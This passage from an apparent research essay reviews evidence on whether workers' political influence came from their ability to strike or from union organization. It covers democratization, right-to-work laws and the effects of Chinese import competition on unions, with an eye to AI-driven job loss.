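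Mass protest has also worked much better in some periods than in others. In *Only a Moment in Time?*, Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026) tested whether campaigns for democracy with at least 1,000 participants made a transition to democracy more likely, either during the campaign or in the two years after it. Over the whole period they studied, from 1900 to 2019, campaigns did. But when the researchers let the effect change over time, it was clearly positive only from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s. For most of the twentieth century, protest often helped to remove a ruler but rarely brought democracy. Since the Arab Spring, the 2011 uprisings across the Middle East and North Africa, protest has had no detectable effect on removing rulers or bringing democracy.

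This pattern doesn't depend on a few unusual cases. The peak would flatten noticeably only if more than 20 successful campaigns from the best period had failed. The later decline is somewhat less robust, since changing about ten failures to successes would shrink it substantially. Dahl and colleagues found that neither changes in repression nor changes in the movements' size, diversity and leadership matched the rise and fall. They think whether powerful people had reasons to accept reform explains it better, and that this depended partly on foreign governments. Their data cover mass campaigns of every kind, so strikes may have followed a different path. But their explanation fits Belgium, where workers with similar leverage got opposite results from governments with different things to lose.

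### Fear of revolution and competition among elites

Economists have offered two other explanations for why governments widened the franchise, and neither of them requires workers to stop production. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites gave people the vote to prevent a revolution. In a simple version of their model, the rich receive a share θ of national income, and a revolution would destroy a share μ of it. If the poor took everything that was left, they would have 1 − μ, compared with the 1 − θ they have now. Revolution therefore pays when

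θ > μ

Suppose the rich receive half of a country's income, and a revolution would destroy 30 percent of the total and leave the rest to the poor. The poor would then have 70 percent instead of 50 percent. The rich could offer them money not to revolt, but the danger of revolution is usually temporary. It arises in a war or a slump, when people can organize and the state is weak. A few years later, the rich could take the money back, and poor people who expect this won't accept a promise. Giving them the vote makes the promise more believable, because they can then defend the policy at elections.

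In this model, influence comes from the threat of revolt, which unemployed people can pose as well as workers can. That influence could therefore outlast jobs, until governments could put down a revolt easily and reliably. In Usmani's theory, influence comes from the ability to halt production, so it would disappear along with the jobs.

Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that elites sometimes widened the franchise without any threat, because doing so helped most of their members. When few people can vote, politicians can win by promising favors to a small group of voters, while the rest of the elite helps pay for them. This becomes too expensive as the electorate grows, so politicians do better by offering things that benefit nearly everyone, such as clean water. Lizzeri and Persico apply this argument to nineteenth-century Britain, where fast-growing cities badly needed sewers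 and water supplies. Most existing voters could gain from such spending, even though they had to share power to get it.

The historical record doesn't settle which explanation is right. Naked Capitalism's *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015) cites Roger Congleton's review of democratic reforms between 1830 and 1930, which found that countries adopted essentially all of them by following their existing constitutional rules. No country had a large revolt before every reform, and most had some large demonstrations that brought no obvious reform. This counts against any theory in which elites gave way only to force. But the threat of revolt can lead a government to reform before any revolt happens, and a record of actual revolts misses those cases.

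Each explanation partly fits Belgium in 1893. The strike cut off coal, conservatives feared a full revolution, and the parties were already competing over who should vote. All of this happened within a week, and no statistical method can measure how much each factor contributed to a single decision. The Belgian case shows that a strike could speed up a reform that elites were already considering, but it is much weaker evidence that workers could force through any reform they wanted.

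### General strikes against elected governments

After workers had won the vote, they kept using strikes to influence governments. Hamann, Johnston and Kelly (2013), in *Striking Concessions from Governments*, studied general strikes in 16 West European countries between 1980 and 2009. Unions in eleven of them held such strikes, usually to oppose a proposed government reform. Governments made concessions in more than 40 percent of cases. Social Europe, a political website, puts the rate at 40 percent for the 2000s alone, so unions were still winning concessions after two decades of falling membership.

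General strikes also became more common in these decades, while economic strikes declined. *Unions against governments* (Kelly, Hamann and Johnston, 2013) calls this puzzling. One possible reason is that the two kinds of strike work differently. A general strike against a government often lasts a day or less, and the economy can make up much of the lost output afterwards. Its main effect may be to show ministers how many people oppose a policy and how well the unions can mobilize them before the next election. If so, unions won many of these concessions more through organization and votes than through lost production.

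Teachers and other public employees rely on similar pressure when they strike, even over their own contracts. A government has no profits to threaten, so public-sector strikes generally work by putting political pressure on officials (Hertel-Fernandez, Naidu and Reich 2019). This makes public opinion especially important. A school strike gives teachers some leverage by inconveniencing parents, but whether parents blame the teachers or the government can decide who wins.

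The 40 percent figure is hard to interpret as a measure of union power. It counts how often a concession followed a strike, but some governments might have softened their plans anyway. It also leaves out governments that gave way before a strike began. Unions may also choose to strike when they expect to win. Hamann and colleagues found that the chance of a concession varied with the type of party in power, which fits the view that governments weighed political as well as economic damage.

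Changing economic conditions shifted general strikes toward austerity, meaning cuts to public spending or benefits. The share of general strikes about austerity rose from 15 percent in the 1980s to 72 percent between 2008 and 2012, according to *Political Exchange between Trade Unions and Governments in an Age of Austerity* (2014) by the same three researchers. They expected governments under pressure to cut spending to be more likely to act without the unions' agreement. Many of the later strikes tried to stop a government from taking something away, so even workers who won a concession may have ended up worse off than before the government announced its plan.

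### Why American strikes stopped paying

Strikes against employers have become rarer and less effective in the United States. *Economic Outcomes of Strikers in an Era of Weak Unions* (Massenkoff and Wilmers, 2024) reports that the number of workers taking part in strikes fell by 90 percent between 1970 and 2000. In a long-running household survey, strikers' wages rose by 5 to 10 percent before the 1980s, but strikes after 1981 brought no wage gain on average. Other surveys and union contracts show no gains in hours or benefits either.

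Federal law barred air traffic controllers from striking, and in 1981 President Reagan fired those who did and permanently replaced them. The strikers seemed to have great leverage, since planes can't fly safely without controllers. They lost because supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who stayed at work could do enough of the job to keep many flights going. Many private firms then took a harder line with their own strikers.

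Massenkoff and Wilmers attribute the loss of strike gains partly to broader structural changes in the labor market, not only to the firing of the controllers. The kinds of strikes may also have changed. If unions after 1981 mostly struck to resist pay cuts, keeping wages level might have been a partial success. Still, workers lose pay during a strike, and an average gain of zero gives them little reason to start one.

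These results concern pay rather than politics, but a union whose strikes win nothing can lose members and the dues that fund its political work. Legislators also have less reason to settle a dispute quickly if the employer can outlast the strikers. In the United States, workers' economic leverage fell a long way while most people still had jobs.

### Winning rights and keeping them

There is fairly good evidence that leverage helped people win political rights. Strikers in Belgium forced a decision on the vote, industrial employment predicts democracy across many countries, and campaigns that included industrial workers or unions did better than others. Leverage wasn't enough by itself, since the 1902 strike failed. It also doesn't seem to have been necessary for every reform, if Lizzeri and Persico are right that some elites had their own reasons to share power.

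There is much less evidence that people need leverage to keep those rights. *Democracy's Morbid Symptoms* (2019), a political essay, argues that they do, noting that labor's worldwide decline has coincided with extreme inequality and the return of a nationalist right. This is weak evidence, because trade, technology and the media changed in the same decades. American workers still had the vote in 2000, after strike participation had fallen by 90 percent. Manufacturing and mining have shrunk as a share of employment across the rich world since the 1970s, and most of those countries are still democracies. If the right to vote depended closely on industrial workers' ability to stop production, more of those countries should have lost it by now.

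Other groups may have an interest in protecting democracy. Ansell and Samuels (2015), in *Inequality and Democratic Survival*, argue that whether a democracy lasts depends more on competition between economic elites than on conflict between rich and poor. They associate unequal ownership of land with democratic collapse. On their view, a population without jobs might keep its elections if several powerful groups each preferred elections to rule by one of the others. That would be less likely if a few closely allied companies controlled most of the AI.

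Keeping the vote is also a low standard, because a government can hold fair elections and still pay less attention to what most voters want. None of the studies of democratization measures that, and none covers a society that could do without its workers. Evelyne Huber and John Stephens, two of the scholars best known for crediting democracy to the organized working class, accept a similar limit on their own theory. In the newsletter *Democracy and Autocracy*, they look back after three decades and describe the book that set out the theory as "very much a book about democracy in the industrial age".

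## How much influence did workers lose when their organizations weakened?

Political scientists use the term responsiveness for how closely legislators' votes or government policy follow a group's preferences. Larry Bartels found in 2008 that US senators' votes followed the views of affluent constituents much more closely than those of middle-income constituents, and hardly followed the views of the poor. Other researchers have since found similar gaps in the House of Representatives, in state policy and in several other rich democracies.

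If organization gave workers influence, the gap between rich and poor should be narrower where unions are stronger, and it should widen when something weakens unions while employers need union members as much as before. Researchers have tested both predictions in the United States.

### Measuring whose views count

*Reducing Unequal Representation* (Becher and Stegmueller, 2020) matches the recorded votes of House members to the answers of 223,000 survey respondents, who were given descriptions of actual bills and asked how they would have voted. An earlier version, *Curbing Unequal Representation* (2019), covers 27 votes between 2005 and 2012, including those on the minimum wage, the Affordable Care Act and a trade agreement with Central America. Because citizens and legislators faced the same question, the researchers did not have to guess which vote would satisfy someone with, say, a vaguely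 favorable view of free trade.

Within each district, Becher and Stegmueller compared the third of people with the lowest family incomes to the third with the highest. The average cutoffs were about $39,000 and $81,000, so the "affluent" group included many ordinary two-earner households as well as the rich. The survey wasn't representative of each district, so they used about 3 million census records to estimate what each income group wanted. They took union membership from reports that nearly 30,000 local unions filed with the Department of Labor. Filing a false report is a crime, so these figures are more trustworthy than survey answers, but they exclude unions that represent only state and local government employees.

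In simplified form, their model is

Chance of a yes vote = a + (b₁ + c₁U) × L + (b₂ + c₂U) × H

L and H are support for the bill among low-income and high-income constituents, and U is union membership in the district (on a logarithmic scale). Each is measured in standard deviations from its average, where a standard deviation is a typical-sized difference. The constant a varies from district to district. b₁ and b₂ are legislators' responsiveness to each group where union membership is average, and c₁ and c₂ are how much that responsiveness changes where membership is one standard deviation higher. If unions make representation more equal, c₁ should be positive, and c₂ should be zero or negative.

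When Becher and Stegmueller left unions out of their model, they found that a one-standard-deviation rise in support among the affluent made a matching vote 13.6 percentage points more likely. The same rise among the poor made it only 1.6 points more likely, an effect not distinguishable from zero.

### The effect of stronger unions

In districts where union membership was one standard deviation higher, legislators were about six to eight percentage points more responsive to the poor and less responsive to the affluent. In one of the main estimates, responsiveness was 7.6 points higher for the poor and 5.2 points lower for the affluent. Applying these differences to the figures above gives about 9 points for the poor and 8 for the affluent, which fits Becher and Stegmueller's conclusion that legislators in districts with relatively strong unions were about equally responsive to both.

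The effect has the same direction in every version of the model, but its size depends on what else the model includes. For the poor, it is 11 points in the simplest version and 4.5 points when the model also accounts for state labor laws, local civic life, and the district's income, education, racial makeup and manufacturing employment.

Union membership may still not be what makes legislators more attentive. Districts where people readily join organizations may have both stronger unions and more attentive legislators, and friendly politicians may pass laws that help unions grow. Becher and Stegmueller therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects union membership but shouldn't affect legislators' votes in any other way. They chose the share of a district's workers employed in mining and steel in 1950.

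By the early 1950s, unions had organized nearly every coal mine, metal mine and steel plant in the country, even in the South, where other employers mostly kept them out. Mines were located where the ore and coal were, and steel plants had to be near their raw materials, so local politics had little effect on where either was built. These unions then spent money organizing other workplaces nearby, and workers who changed industries brought their experience of unions with them. The economist Thomas Holmes found that health care and wholesale establishments near the old mines and steel plants were more likely to be unionized in the 1990s. Becher and Stegmueller got their estimate of 7.6 points by using only the part of current union membership that this history predicts.

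The method fails if mining left behind anything else that helps poor people today, such as another organization that speaks for them. Becher and Stegmueller concede they can't fully rule this out, though their findings hold when they account for churches and other measures of community life.

The history behind the instrument also shows that organization can outlast the jobs that first supported it. Miners' unions helped create unions in other industries, and those unions were still affecting votes in Congress more than fifty years later. But the unions survived by recruiting workers whose employers needed them. If AI took over most jobs at once, unions would have few such workplaces to move into.

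Unions gained this influence partly through campaign money and partly by affecting who was elected. In districts where union membership was one standard deviation higher, sitting members of Congress received about $178,500 more from labor donors. These districts were also more likely to elect Democrats. Members who received more labor money were more responsive to the poor, as were Democrats. The union effect was larger on bills where the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, had taken a position beforehand, as one would expect if unions were pressing members for their votes.

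Some of the measured responsiveness probably comes from electing Democrats, who vote with their party on bills that poorer constituents happen to favor, rather than from legislators listening to those constituents. Poor people's legislators still vote as they wanted in these cases, but only if a party has taken up their cause.

The study also compares strongly and weakly unionized districts over the same few years. Union membership within each district barely changed, so the study can't directly show how much legislators' attention to workers fell as unions declined.

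### Do rich and poor want different things?

Critics of this research point out that income groups often agree. When both the poor and the rich support a bill, the poor get what they want even if legislators listen only to the rich, so it is hard to tell whom the legislators were following. In Becher and Stegmueller's data, support for a bill differed between the two groups by 17 percentage points on average. In a tenth of cases the difference was 3 points or less, and in another tenth it was at least 32. Even with a 17-point difference, majorities of both groups can support a bill, for example when 75 percent of the poor and 58 percent of the rich favor it.

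But richer and poorer people disagreed widely on some important bills. In nearly every district, poorer people were more supportive of raising the minimum wage and of the Affordable Care Act, while richer people were more supportive of the Central American trade agreement. Legislators who followed only their richer constituents would have disappointed many poorer ones on these votes.

Measurement error could also exaggerate the gap in legislators' responsiveness to rich and poor. Surveys usually include few poor people from any one district, and random error in estimating a group's opinion makes legislators look less responsive to that group than they are. If poor people's views were harder to measure than rich people's, the gap would look too large. That would not by itself explain the union effect, because the error would also have to be smaller in districts with strong unions.

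Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, however, concluded in 2014 that mass-based interest groups, including unions, have little or no independent influence on US policy. This can be consistent with Becher and Stegmueller's results, because a union may win its own representative's vote and the bill may still fail. An eight-point rise in responsiveness therefore doesn't mean that poor people got eight percent more of the laws they wanted. Becher and Stegmueller do think the effect was large enough to change the outcome of some important votes.

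### Many small unions or a few large ones

Unions with the same number of members can differ greatly in how active those members are. In *Local Union Organization and Lawmaking in the U.S. Congress*, Becher, Stegmueller and Käppner (2018) examined how members were spread across local unions, the branches that workers join. For each House district, they calculated the share of all union members who belonged to the four largest locals. California's 4th and 12th districts each had about 40,000 union members in the late 2000s, but the four largest locals had 92 percent of them in the 4th and about half in the 12th.

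Among districts with the same level of union membership, representatives voted more liberally and were more likely to support the unions' position on important bills where members were spread across more local unions. This held after Becher and colleagues accounted for business donations, the number of firms in the district and how much employment was concentrated in a few of them.

Becher and colleagues think social pressure in small unions outweighs the problems of having many of them in a district. Each leader may leave the political work to the others, and dozens of small unions should find it harder to agree on what they want than a few large ones would. But a typical local has slightly more than 100 members, few enough that people notice who turns up to help with a campaign, so anyone who wants their respect has a reason to take part. Staying at home is easier in a local with thousands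 of members.

If this explanation is right, an organization of people without jobs would probably do better with many small chapters than with one large mailing list. It would also have to arrange for the same people to meet regularly, as coworkers do without planning it.

### Right-to-work laws at state borders

Right-to-work laws let workers stop paying the union that represents them, which can cut the union's income without reducing employers' need for workers. *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box* (Feigenbaum, Hertel-Fernandez and Williamson, 2018) compares counties on opposite sides of borders between states with and without such laws from 1980 to 2016. Most of the evidence comes from seven states whose right-to-work status changed during those years: Texas, Oklahoma, Indiana, Wisconsin, West Virginia, Idaho and Michigan.

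Neighboring counties resemble each other much more than whole states do. Before the laws passed, the paired counties also showed no sign of diverging politically. The researchers therefore took the change in a county whose state adopted a law, subtracted the change in the paired county across the border, and attributed the difference to the law. They had to compare whole states for some outcomes because nobody had collected the data by county.

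| Outcome | Estimated change after a right-to-work law, in percentage points | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic share of the presidential vote | Down 3.5 | Neighboring counties |
| Turnout in presidential elections | Down 2 | Neighboring counties |
| Democratic share of state legislative seats | Down 5 to 11 | Whole states |
| Non-professional workers who said someone had urged them to register or vote | Down 11 | Whole states |
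| Unions' share of campaign contributions | Down about 1 to 3 | Whole states |
| Working-class share of state legislators | Down 1 to 3 | Whole states |

The first two results are the most reliable. Even a one-point drop in the last would be proportionally large, because only 3 percent of state legislators came from working-class jobs in 2007. The share of people urged to vote fell only among non-professional workers, the group unions were most likely to reach. Democrats didn't make up the lost union money from other donors.

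State policy also moved to the right, by more than one standard deviation on a scale that combines 148 policies. That is roughly the average difference between Connecticut and West Virginia. The evidence on particular policies was weaker. States with right-to-work laws seemed less likely to set a minimum wage above the federal one, but that estimate was imprecise, and top income tax rates showed no clear pattern.

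Feigenbaum and colleagues traced the political losses partly to shrinking union budgets. After Michigan passed its right-to-work law in 2012, the combined revenue of eight large unions there fell nearly 10 percent from its 2011 level. Revenue fell 40 percent at AFSCME, which represents mostly government employees, and more than 10 percent at each of the two teachers' unions. The United Auto Workers' revenue rose slightly, probably because the car industry was recovering and hiring. The union's income depended on employers' demand for workers as well as on the law.

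Unions also had to spend more to persuade people to keep paying. Seven of the eight Michigan unions cut their political spending over the four years after the law passed. The head of the Indiana AFL-CIO told the researchers that unions there were "trying to put our money back into our membership".

#### Are the effects too large?

A fall of 3.5 points in the Democratic vote is large, since other researchers estimate that the law lowers union membership by only about two to three points. Lower turnout can't explain all of it. Suppose 55 percent of adults vote, half of them for each party. If turnout falls by two points and every missing voter is a Democrat, the Democratic share drops from 50 percent to 25.5 / 53, or about 48.1 percent, which is just over half of the estimated fall. The rest must come from people who voted differently, or from something else in the same states.

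Unions might have changed people's votes. They talk to members all year, whereas campaigns contact voters shortly before an election. Field experiments suggest that ordinary campaign contact changes few people's choice of candidate. But several of the states adopted right-to-work laws just after Republicans won full control of their governments and began passing other conservative laws.

Feigenbaum and colleagues found that the fall in the Democratic vote remained when they accounted for strict voter identification laws and for bills promoted by ALEC, a network of conservative legislators and businesses. Accounting for the ALEC bills made the turnout effect somewhat smaller and much less certain. Dropping any one state made little difference. Right-to-work laws probably reduced the Democratic vote, though 3.5 points may overstate the drop.

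The Democratic vote is also an imperfect measure of workers' influence, since many workers vote Republican. Lower turnout, less personal contact with voters and fewer working-class legislators are more direct signs that workers had less say.

#### Organization or bargaining power?

Right-to-work laws weaken bargaining as well as political organizing. A union with less income has a smaller strike fund, and its members may win less from their employer. Some members might then lose interest in the union's candidates, even if it campaigned as hard as before. The laws could therefore reduce workers' economic leverage even though employers need their labor as much as before.

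The timing suggests that organization mattered more than pay. The political effects began to appear in the first elections after a law passed, when many existing contracts still required workers to pay fees but unions had already begun moving staff and money out of politics to prepare. Weaker contracts would have taken longer to affect people's pay, and studies disagree about whether these laws lower wages at all.

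Employers' need for workers doesn't seem to have fallen either. The border counties with right-to-work laws had slightly lower unemployment and more manufacturing jobs than their neighbors. This makes the laws a cleaner test of the effect of organization than import competition, which reduced demand for the work and which Becher and Stegmueller have studied elsewhere.

Workers in these counties were about as useful to their employers after the laws as before, yet they lost political influence. Being needed by employers evidently doesn't protect people's influence if their organizations weaken. This doesn't show that a strong organization would be enough for people no employer needed, because all of these unions still had employed members who could pay dues.

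#### Effects on elections themselves

Weaker unions may also make it easier for state governments to change how elections work. In *Right to Work or Right to Vote* (2025), Frymer, Grumbach and Hill found that right-to-work laws substantially lowered the quality of electoral democracy in the states that passed them after 2000, even after accounting for Republican control of the state government. Their index, which combines 51 measures such as how long people wait to vote and whether district maps favor one party, fell by about half a standard deviation.

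This result is less certain than the one on votes. Indiana and Michigan adopted right-to-work laws and drew new district maps at nearly the same time, and the same politicians may have wanted both. The effect was smaller but still clear when the researchers left those two states out. They still advise caution about whether the laws were the cause. If they were, unions had been helping to protect the elections through which all citizens, union members or not, exert influence.

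### Teachers and other public employees

During the 1960s and 1970s, many states also strengthened unions by passing laws that required school districts and other public employers to bargain with them. Patrick Flavin and Michael Hartney (2015), in *When Government Subsidizes Its Own*, treat such laws as a public subsidy for political mobilization. A state needs roughly the same number of teachers whether or not it bargains with them, so any political gain from a bargaining law is more likely to come from organization than from greater demand for teachers.

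These unions became some of the biggest political spenders. In 2011, the United Auto Workers spent $11.9 million on politics in Michigan, a center of the American car industry. The National Education Association, the larger of the two national teachers' unions, spent $7.8 million there, and AFSCME spent $3.9 million. Public employees have an unusual reason to spend money on politics, because the officials they help elect may later negotiate with them.

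Their dependence on legal rights also makes them vulnerable. In 2011, Wisconsin passed Act 10, which ended most collective bargaining for about 175,000 public employees but spared police officers and firefighters. The Republican leader of the state senate said that if the unions lost their money, President Obama would find it much harder to win Wisconsin. Obama still won the state the following year. Tennessee also banned collective bargaining by teachers in 2011, and their union's revenue fell by a quarter.

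In 2018, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Janus v. AFSCME* that no government employee has to pay fees to a union. This extended the right-to-work rule to every public workplace. About a third of public employees still belonged to a union in 2025, so membership did not collapse. But the unions also lost the fees that nonmembers had been paying, a loss that membership figures don't show.

Such changes can also be reversed. Michigan repealed its right-to-work law in 2023, after Democrats won control of the legislature. A union that has lost legal protections can sometimes regain them if it keeps enough organization to help its allies win elections.

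Feigenbaum and colleagues could not separate the effects of right-to-work laws on public unions from those on private ones. Public and private unions often support each other's campaigns, so weakening either can hurt both. When the researchers accounted for teachers' bargaining rights in each state, their main results stayed about the same. Becher and Stegmueller found that the effect on responsiveness was similar for public and private unions.

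### Do unions speak for anyone else?

Unions exist to serve their members, so their political influence could do less for everyone else, and a union that gains influence doesn't always give ordinary citizens more of it. In the late nineteenth century, for example, the American Federation of Labor supported laws against Chinese workers. A teachers' union that wins higher salaries may leave a school district with less money for other things.

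The research on responsiveness gives some reason to think that unions also benefit people who aren't members. It measures how responsive legislators are to the poorest third of people in a district, and most union members aren't in that group. The median full-time member earned about $73,000 in 2025, well above the average cutoff of $39,000, even allowing for inflation since the study. If unions had helped only their own members, responsiveness to the poorest third should have changed much less.

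Gilens compared the positions of national unions with public opinion on several hundred issues. The unions' positions matched the preferences of less well-off Americans most closely. Unions also bring some non-members to the polls, through canvassing and through members' conversations with friends and family. A person without a job might therefore benefit from unions without paying dues.

That help has limits, because the union decides where to spend its money. Becher and Stegmueller found a larger effect on bills where the AFL-CIO had taken a position, which suggests that poor people benefited most when they wanted something unions were already fighting for. Unions might support people displaced by AI on unemployment benefits, which employed members could need themselves. Displaced people would have less reason to expect help in winning an income for those who never work again, which union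 members would have to pay for through their taxes.

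## What happened where trade and robots made workers less needed?

Imports and robots reduce employers' need for particular workers without changing union law, whereas a right-to-work law changes union law but leaves that need roughly the same. If political influence depends on economic leverage, workers should have lost the most influence where foreign goods or machines replaced the most work. If unions shrank mainly for reasons other than trade and automation, their decline is a poorer guide to what would happen to people whose work nobody needs.

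### How much of union decline was economic?

Union density in private firms can fall because unionized workplaces lose jobs while others add them, or because unions organize too few new workplaces to keep up. *Round Up the Usual Suspects* (Farber and Western, 2000) separated these two causes for the United States from 1973 to 1998. It found that most of the fall came from the difference in job growth, and that changes in how many new workers unions organized had relatively little effect. According to the blog post *What Happened to American Unions?*, employment shrank by an average of 2.9 percent a year at unionized firms and grew by 2.8 percent at nonunion firms.

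Those rates are enough to explain the whole fall. In 1973, 24.5 percent of private-sector workers belonged to unions, or about 0.32 members for every nonmember (24.5 / 75.5). At those rates, the ratio is multiplied by 0.971 / 1.028 each year and falls to about 0.08 after 25 years, which is a union density of about 7 percent. The actual figure in 1998 was 9.5 percent, so new organizing replaced only a small part of the loss.

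This arithmetic shows where unions lost members but not why. Farber and Western attribute the difference in growth largely to market and regulatory forces. But a firm that closes a unionized plant and opens a nonunion one in another state produces the same difference, even if it needs as many workers as before.

The Economic Policy Institute puts most of the blame on weak labor law and employers' opposition. (Two of the three researchers behind its 2020 analysis had worked in the labor movement.) American workers who want a union usually have to hold an election run by the National Labor Relations Board, win it, and then get their employer to sign a first contract. Every step became harder:

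- More than 1 percent of employed people took part in such an election each year in the 1950s and 1960s, compared with 0.29 percent in the 1980s.
- Workers won 80 percent of elections in the 1940s but were losing more than half of them by 1977.
- In the 1950s, 86 percent of workers who chose a union got a first contract. By the 1990s, 56 percent did.

Charges that employers had broken labor law, for example by firing union activists, rose sevenfold between 1950 and 1980. During the 1970s, the number of consulting firms that specialized in keeping unions out grew from a handful to hundreds. Nonunion workers remained interested in unions. About a third said in 1977 and again in 1995 that they would vote for one, and 48 percent said so in 2017.

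The two accounts can be combined. Firms open and close all the time, and new American firms usually start without a union, so union density falls unless unions keep organizing. By 1973, organizing had been declining for two decades, and keeping density steady would have required a return to the organizing rates of the early 1950s. Farber and Western show that unions were losing jobs faster than they could replace them, and the Economic Policy Institute offers a reason why they replaced so few.

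Researchers have also estimated how much of the decline came from changes in the mix of jobs and workers. Their estimates vary widely, partly because the studies counted different things. *Structural Changes in Unionization* (1986) gives the highest estimate, but it covers only the 1970s and early 1980s.

| Estimate | Period | Changes that it counts | Share of the US decline explained |
|---|---|---|---|
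| *Structural Changes in Unionization* | 1973–1981 | Structural changes of many kinds, especially in workers' occupations, education and gender | 58 to 68 percent |
| Economic Policy Institute, simple calculation | 1979–2019 | Manufacturing's share of jobs | About 21 percent |
| Economic Policy Institute, regression | 1979–2019 | The mix of industries, with other characteristics of workers held constant | 16 percent |
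| OECD | 1983–2018 | The mix of occupations, industries, and public and private jobs | 18 percent |

The highest estimate includes changes in who was working, such as the growing share of women and of people with more education. These changes can lower union density without making workers less necessary. They also had about the same importance in earlier decades, when density was falling less than half as fast, so they can't explain why the decline sped up in the 1970s.

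The lower estimates come closer to measuring the effect of lost factory jobs. Manufacturing shrank from 30.2 percent of private nonfarm employment in 1979 to 12.6 percent in 2019. But union coverage also fell sharply in industries where foreign competitors can't easily take over the work, from 48.6 to 8.8 percent in trucking and from 38.2 to 15.1 percent in grocery stores.

Canada is another reason to doubt that technology and trade made union decline unavoidable. Its economy faced similar pressures, yet the OECD describes its union density as relatively stable over four decades. Density rose in Belgium and Iceland. Differences in law and politics therefore seem to have mattered a good deal. Canada's factory unions may still have shrunk, however, because new union members in the public sector can offset losses in private firms in the national average.

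The Economic Policy Institute's calculation probably understates the role of economic change, because it mainly measures how many jobs moved out of manufacturing. Competition can also make employers fight unions harder in the plants that remain. The Supreme Court indicated in 1938 that employers could permanently replace workers who went on strike over pay, but for decades few did. Legal records suggest that employers used permanent replacements in about one of every 80 major stoppages in the 1950s and one of every seven in the ten years after 1981. The rule stayed the same throughout, so something else had made employers more willing to replace strikers.

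President Reagan's firing of the air traffic controllers was one likely cause of union decline, and foreign competition may have been another. *Unions and robots* (Balcázar, 2022) argues that this competition came before both the shift of jobs out of unionized industries and the political turn against unions. Japanese carmakers, which had automated their assembly lines, raised their share of the American market from 11 percent in 1978 to 21 percent in 1980. This gave unionized American firms a stronger reason to cut labor costs, and weak laws made it easier to do so at their workers' expense.

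Economic change therefore probably explains more than a fifth of the decline, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much more. Much of the decline, though, happened at trucking firms, shops and building sites that still needed workers, so the places where demand for labor fell are the most relevant to AI.

### From imports to votes in Congress

Imports from China rose steeply after 1990 and hurt some districts much more than others, depending on what local factories made. In *Global competition, local unions, and political representation*, Becher and Stegmueller traced how these imports affected unions and how unions, in turn, affected votes in the House of Representatives.

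Districts that faced more import competition in the 1990s had weaker unions in the 2000s. Representatives of these districts became less likely to vote for measures that would help people harmed by trade, such as longer unemployment benefits, job training, and aid for workers who lost their jobs to imports. If legislators had responded only to need, they should have become more likely to vote for these measures.

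Becher and Stegmueller estimate that weaker unions account for about half of the fall in support for these compensation bills. Representatives from the affected districts also became less opposed to further trade liberalization, and weaker unions account for about a third of that change.

In its simplest form, the split works like this:

Total effect = direct effect + (effect of imports on unions × effect of unions on votes)

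The direct effect is the part of imports' effect on votes that does not come from changes in union membership. As an invented example, suppose rising imports cut a district's union membership by 10 percent, and each 1 percent cut makes its representative 0.3 percentage points less likely to support compensation. The fall in membership then reduces support by 10 × 0.3 = 3 points. If support fell by 6 points in total, the fall in membership accounts for half of that, and the direct effect is the other 3 points. If membership had not fallen, support would have dropped by 3 points instead of 6.

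The simple formula assumes that losing union members has the same effect on votes in districts that face heavy imports as in those that don't. Becher and Stegmueller used a method that relaxes some of the assumptions of ordinary regression.

Becher and Stegmueller also needed two instrumental variables, one for imports and one for unions. Imports might have risen most in districts whose factories were already failing, and a failing local economy could itself affect votes. They therefore took their instrument for imports from earlier research on trade. The usual version measures how much other rich countries bought from China in the same industries. A badly run furniture factory in North Carolina can't explain why people in other countries also began to buy Chinese furniture.

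That solves only half of the problem, because even if imports had affected districts at random, the districts whose unions held up best might also have had more liberal voters. A comparison would then wrongly credit unions with those voters' influence. The researchers used a second instrument for union strength, based on history and geography, as they had done with mining and steel employment in their study of responsiveness. If that instrument is invalid, the estimate of the unions' share of the effect will be wrong even if the estimate of the total effect is right.

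The union-carried part began with a loss of economic leverage. These unions shrank because employers needed fewer of their members. The direct part could include changes in voters' opinions, in local business lobbying or in which party held the seat, as well as any influence workers had outside their unions. The two parts therefore don't separate organizational power from economic leverage.

The split does show that much of the political damage happened because the organization failed along with the jobs. A union that kept its laid-off members might have prevented some of it. It could have saved at most about half of the lost support for compensation, and only if legislators were as attentive to laid-off members as to employed ones.

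Feigenbaum and Hall's earlier study, *How legislators respond to localized economic shocks* (2015), found that import competition from China made House representatives vote for more protectionism on trade bills between 1990 and 2010, the opposite of what Becher and Stegmueller found. Either response is plausible, because voters who have lost jobs to imports want protection, while the union that used to demand it is losing members. Which influence looks stronger may depend on the bills and years studied. The finding that import competition affected trade votes partly through unions is therefore less secure than the finding on compensation.

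### Did imports shrink unions or move them?

Union membership changes slowly because most members joined workplaces that had long been unionized. *Trade Competition and the Decline in Union Organizing* (Charles, Johnson and Tadjfar, 2021) looks instead at attempts to form new unions. The number of union elections in the United States fell from just over 6,800 in 1964 to just over 1,600 in 2008, and the decline sped up around 2000.

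In October of that year, Congress made China's low tariffs permanent. Until then it had to renew them annually, and if it had ever refused, tariffs on Chinese goods would have jumped to the much higher rates for nonmarket economies. The change removed that risk. Imports then grew most in industries where the jump would have been largest, which gave Charles and colleagues a measure of exposure:

Industry exposure = high tariff rate − low tariff rate

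An area's exposure is the average gap across its industries, weighted by each industry's share of local employment in 1990. In an invented example, a fifth of an area's workers make furniture, which has a gap of 40 percentage points, and the rest work in industries with no gap. The area's exposure is then 0.2 × 40 = 8 points.

Charles and colleagues compared industries a quarter of the way up the range of exposure to Chinese competition with those three quarters of the way up. The more exposed industries held 11 to 21 percent fewer union elections from 2001 to 2007. In the same comparison of local labor markets, the more exposed markets held 15 to 25 percent fewer. The local effect also appeared in industries that faced no Chinese competition.

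These spillovers were much larger than the effect inside the exposed industries. Charles and colleagues estimate that direct exposure kept 32,000 to 57,000 manufacturing workers from becoming unionized over the period. They estimate that exposure through the local labor market did the same to 272,000 to 483,000 workers across all industries, more than eight times as many. These numbers are still small beside a private workforce of more than 100 million, equal to less than half a percentage point of union density. The effects explain nearly all of the acceleration in the decline of union elections after 2000, but not the long decline before it.

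The researchers give different reasons for the two effects. In industries that competed with Chinese goods, firms had less profit to share, so unions could win less. The same move from low to high exposure cut the raise in an average union contract by 18 percent. In the area's other industries, employers might be doing well, but local unemployment had risen and wages had fallen. Anyone fired for organizing would have had more trouble finding another job.

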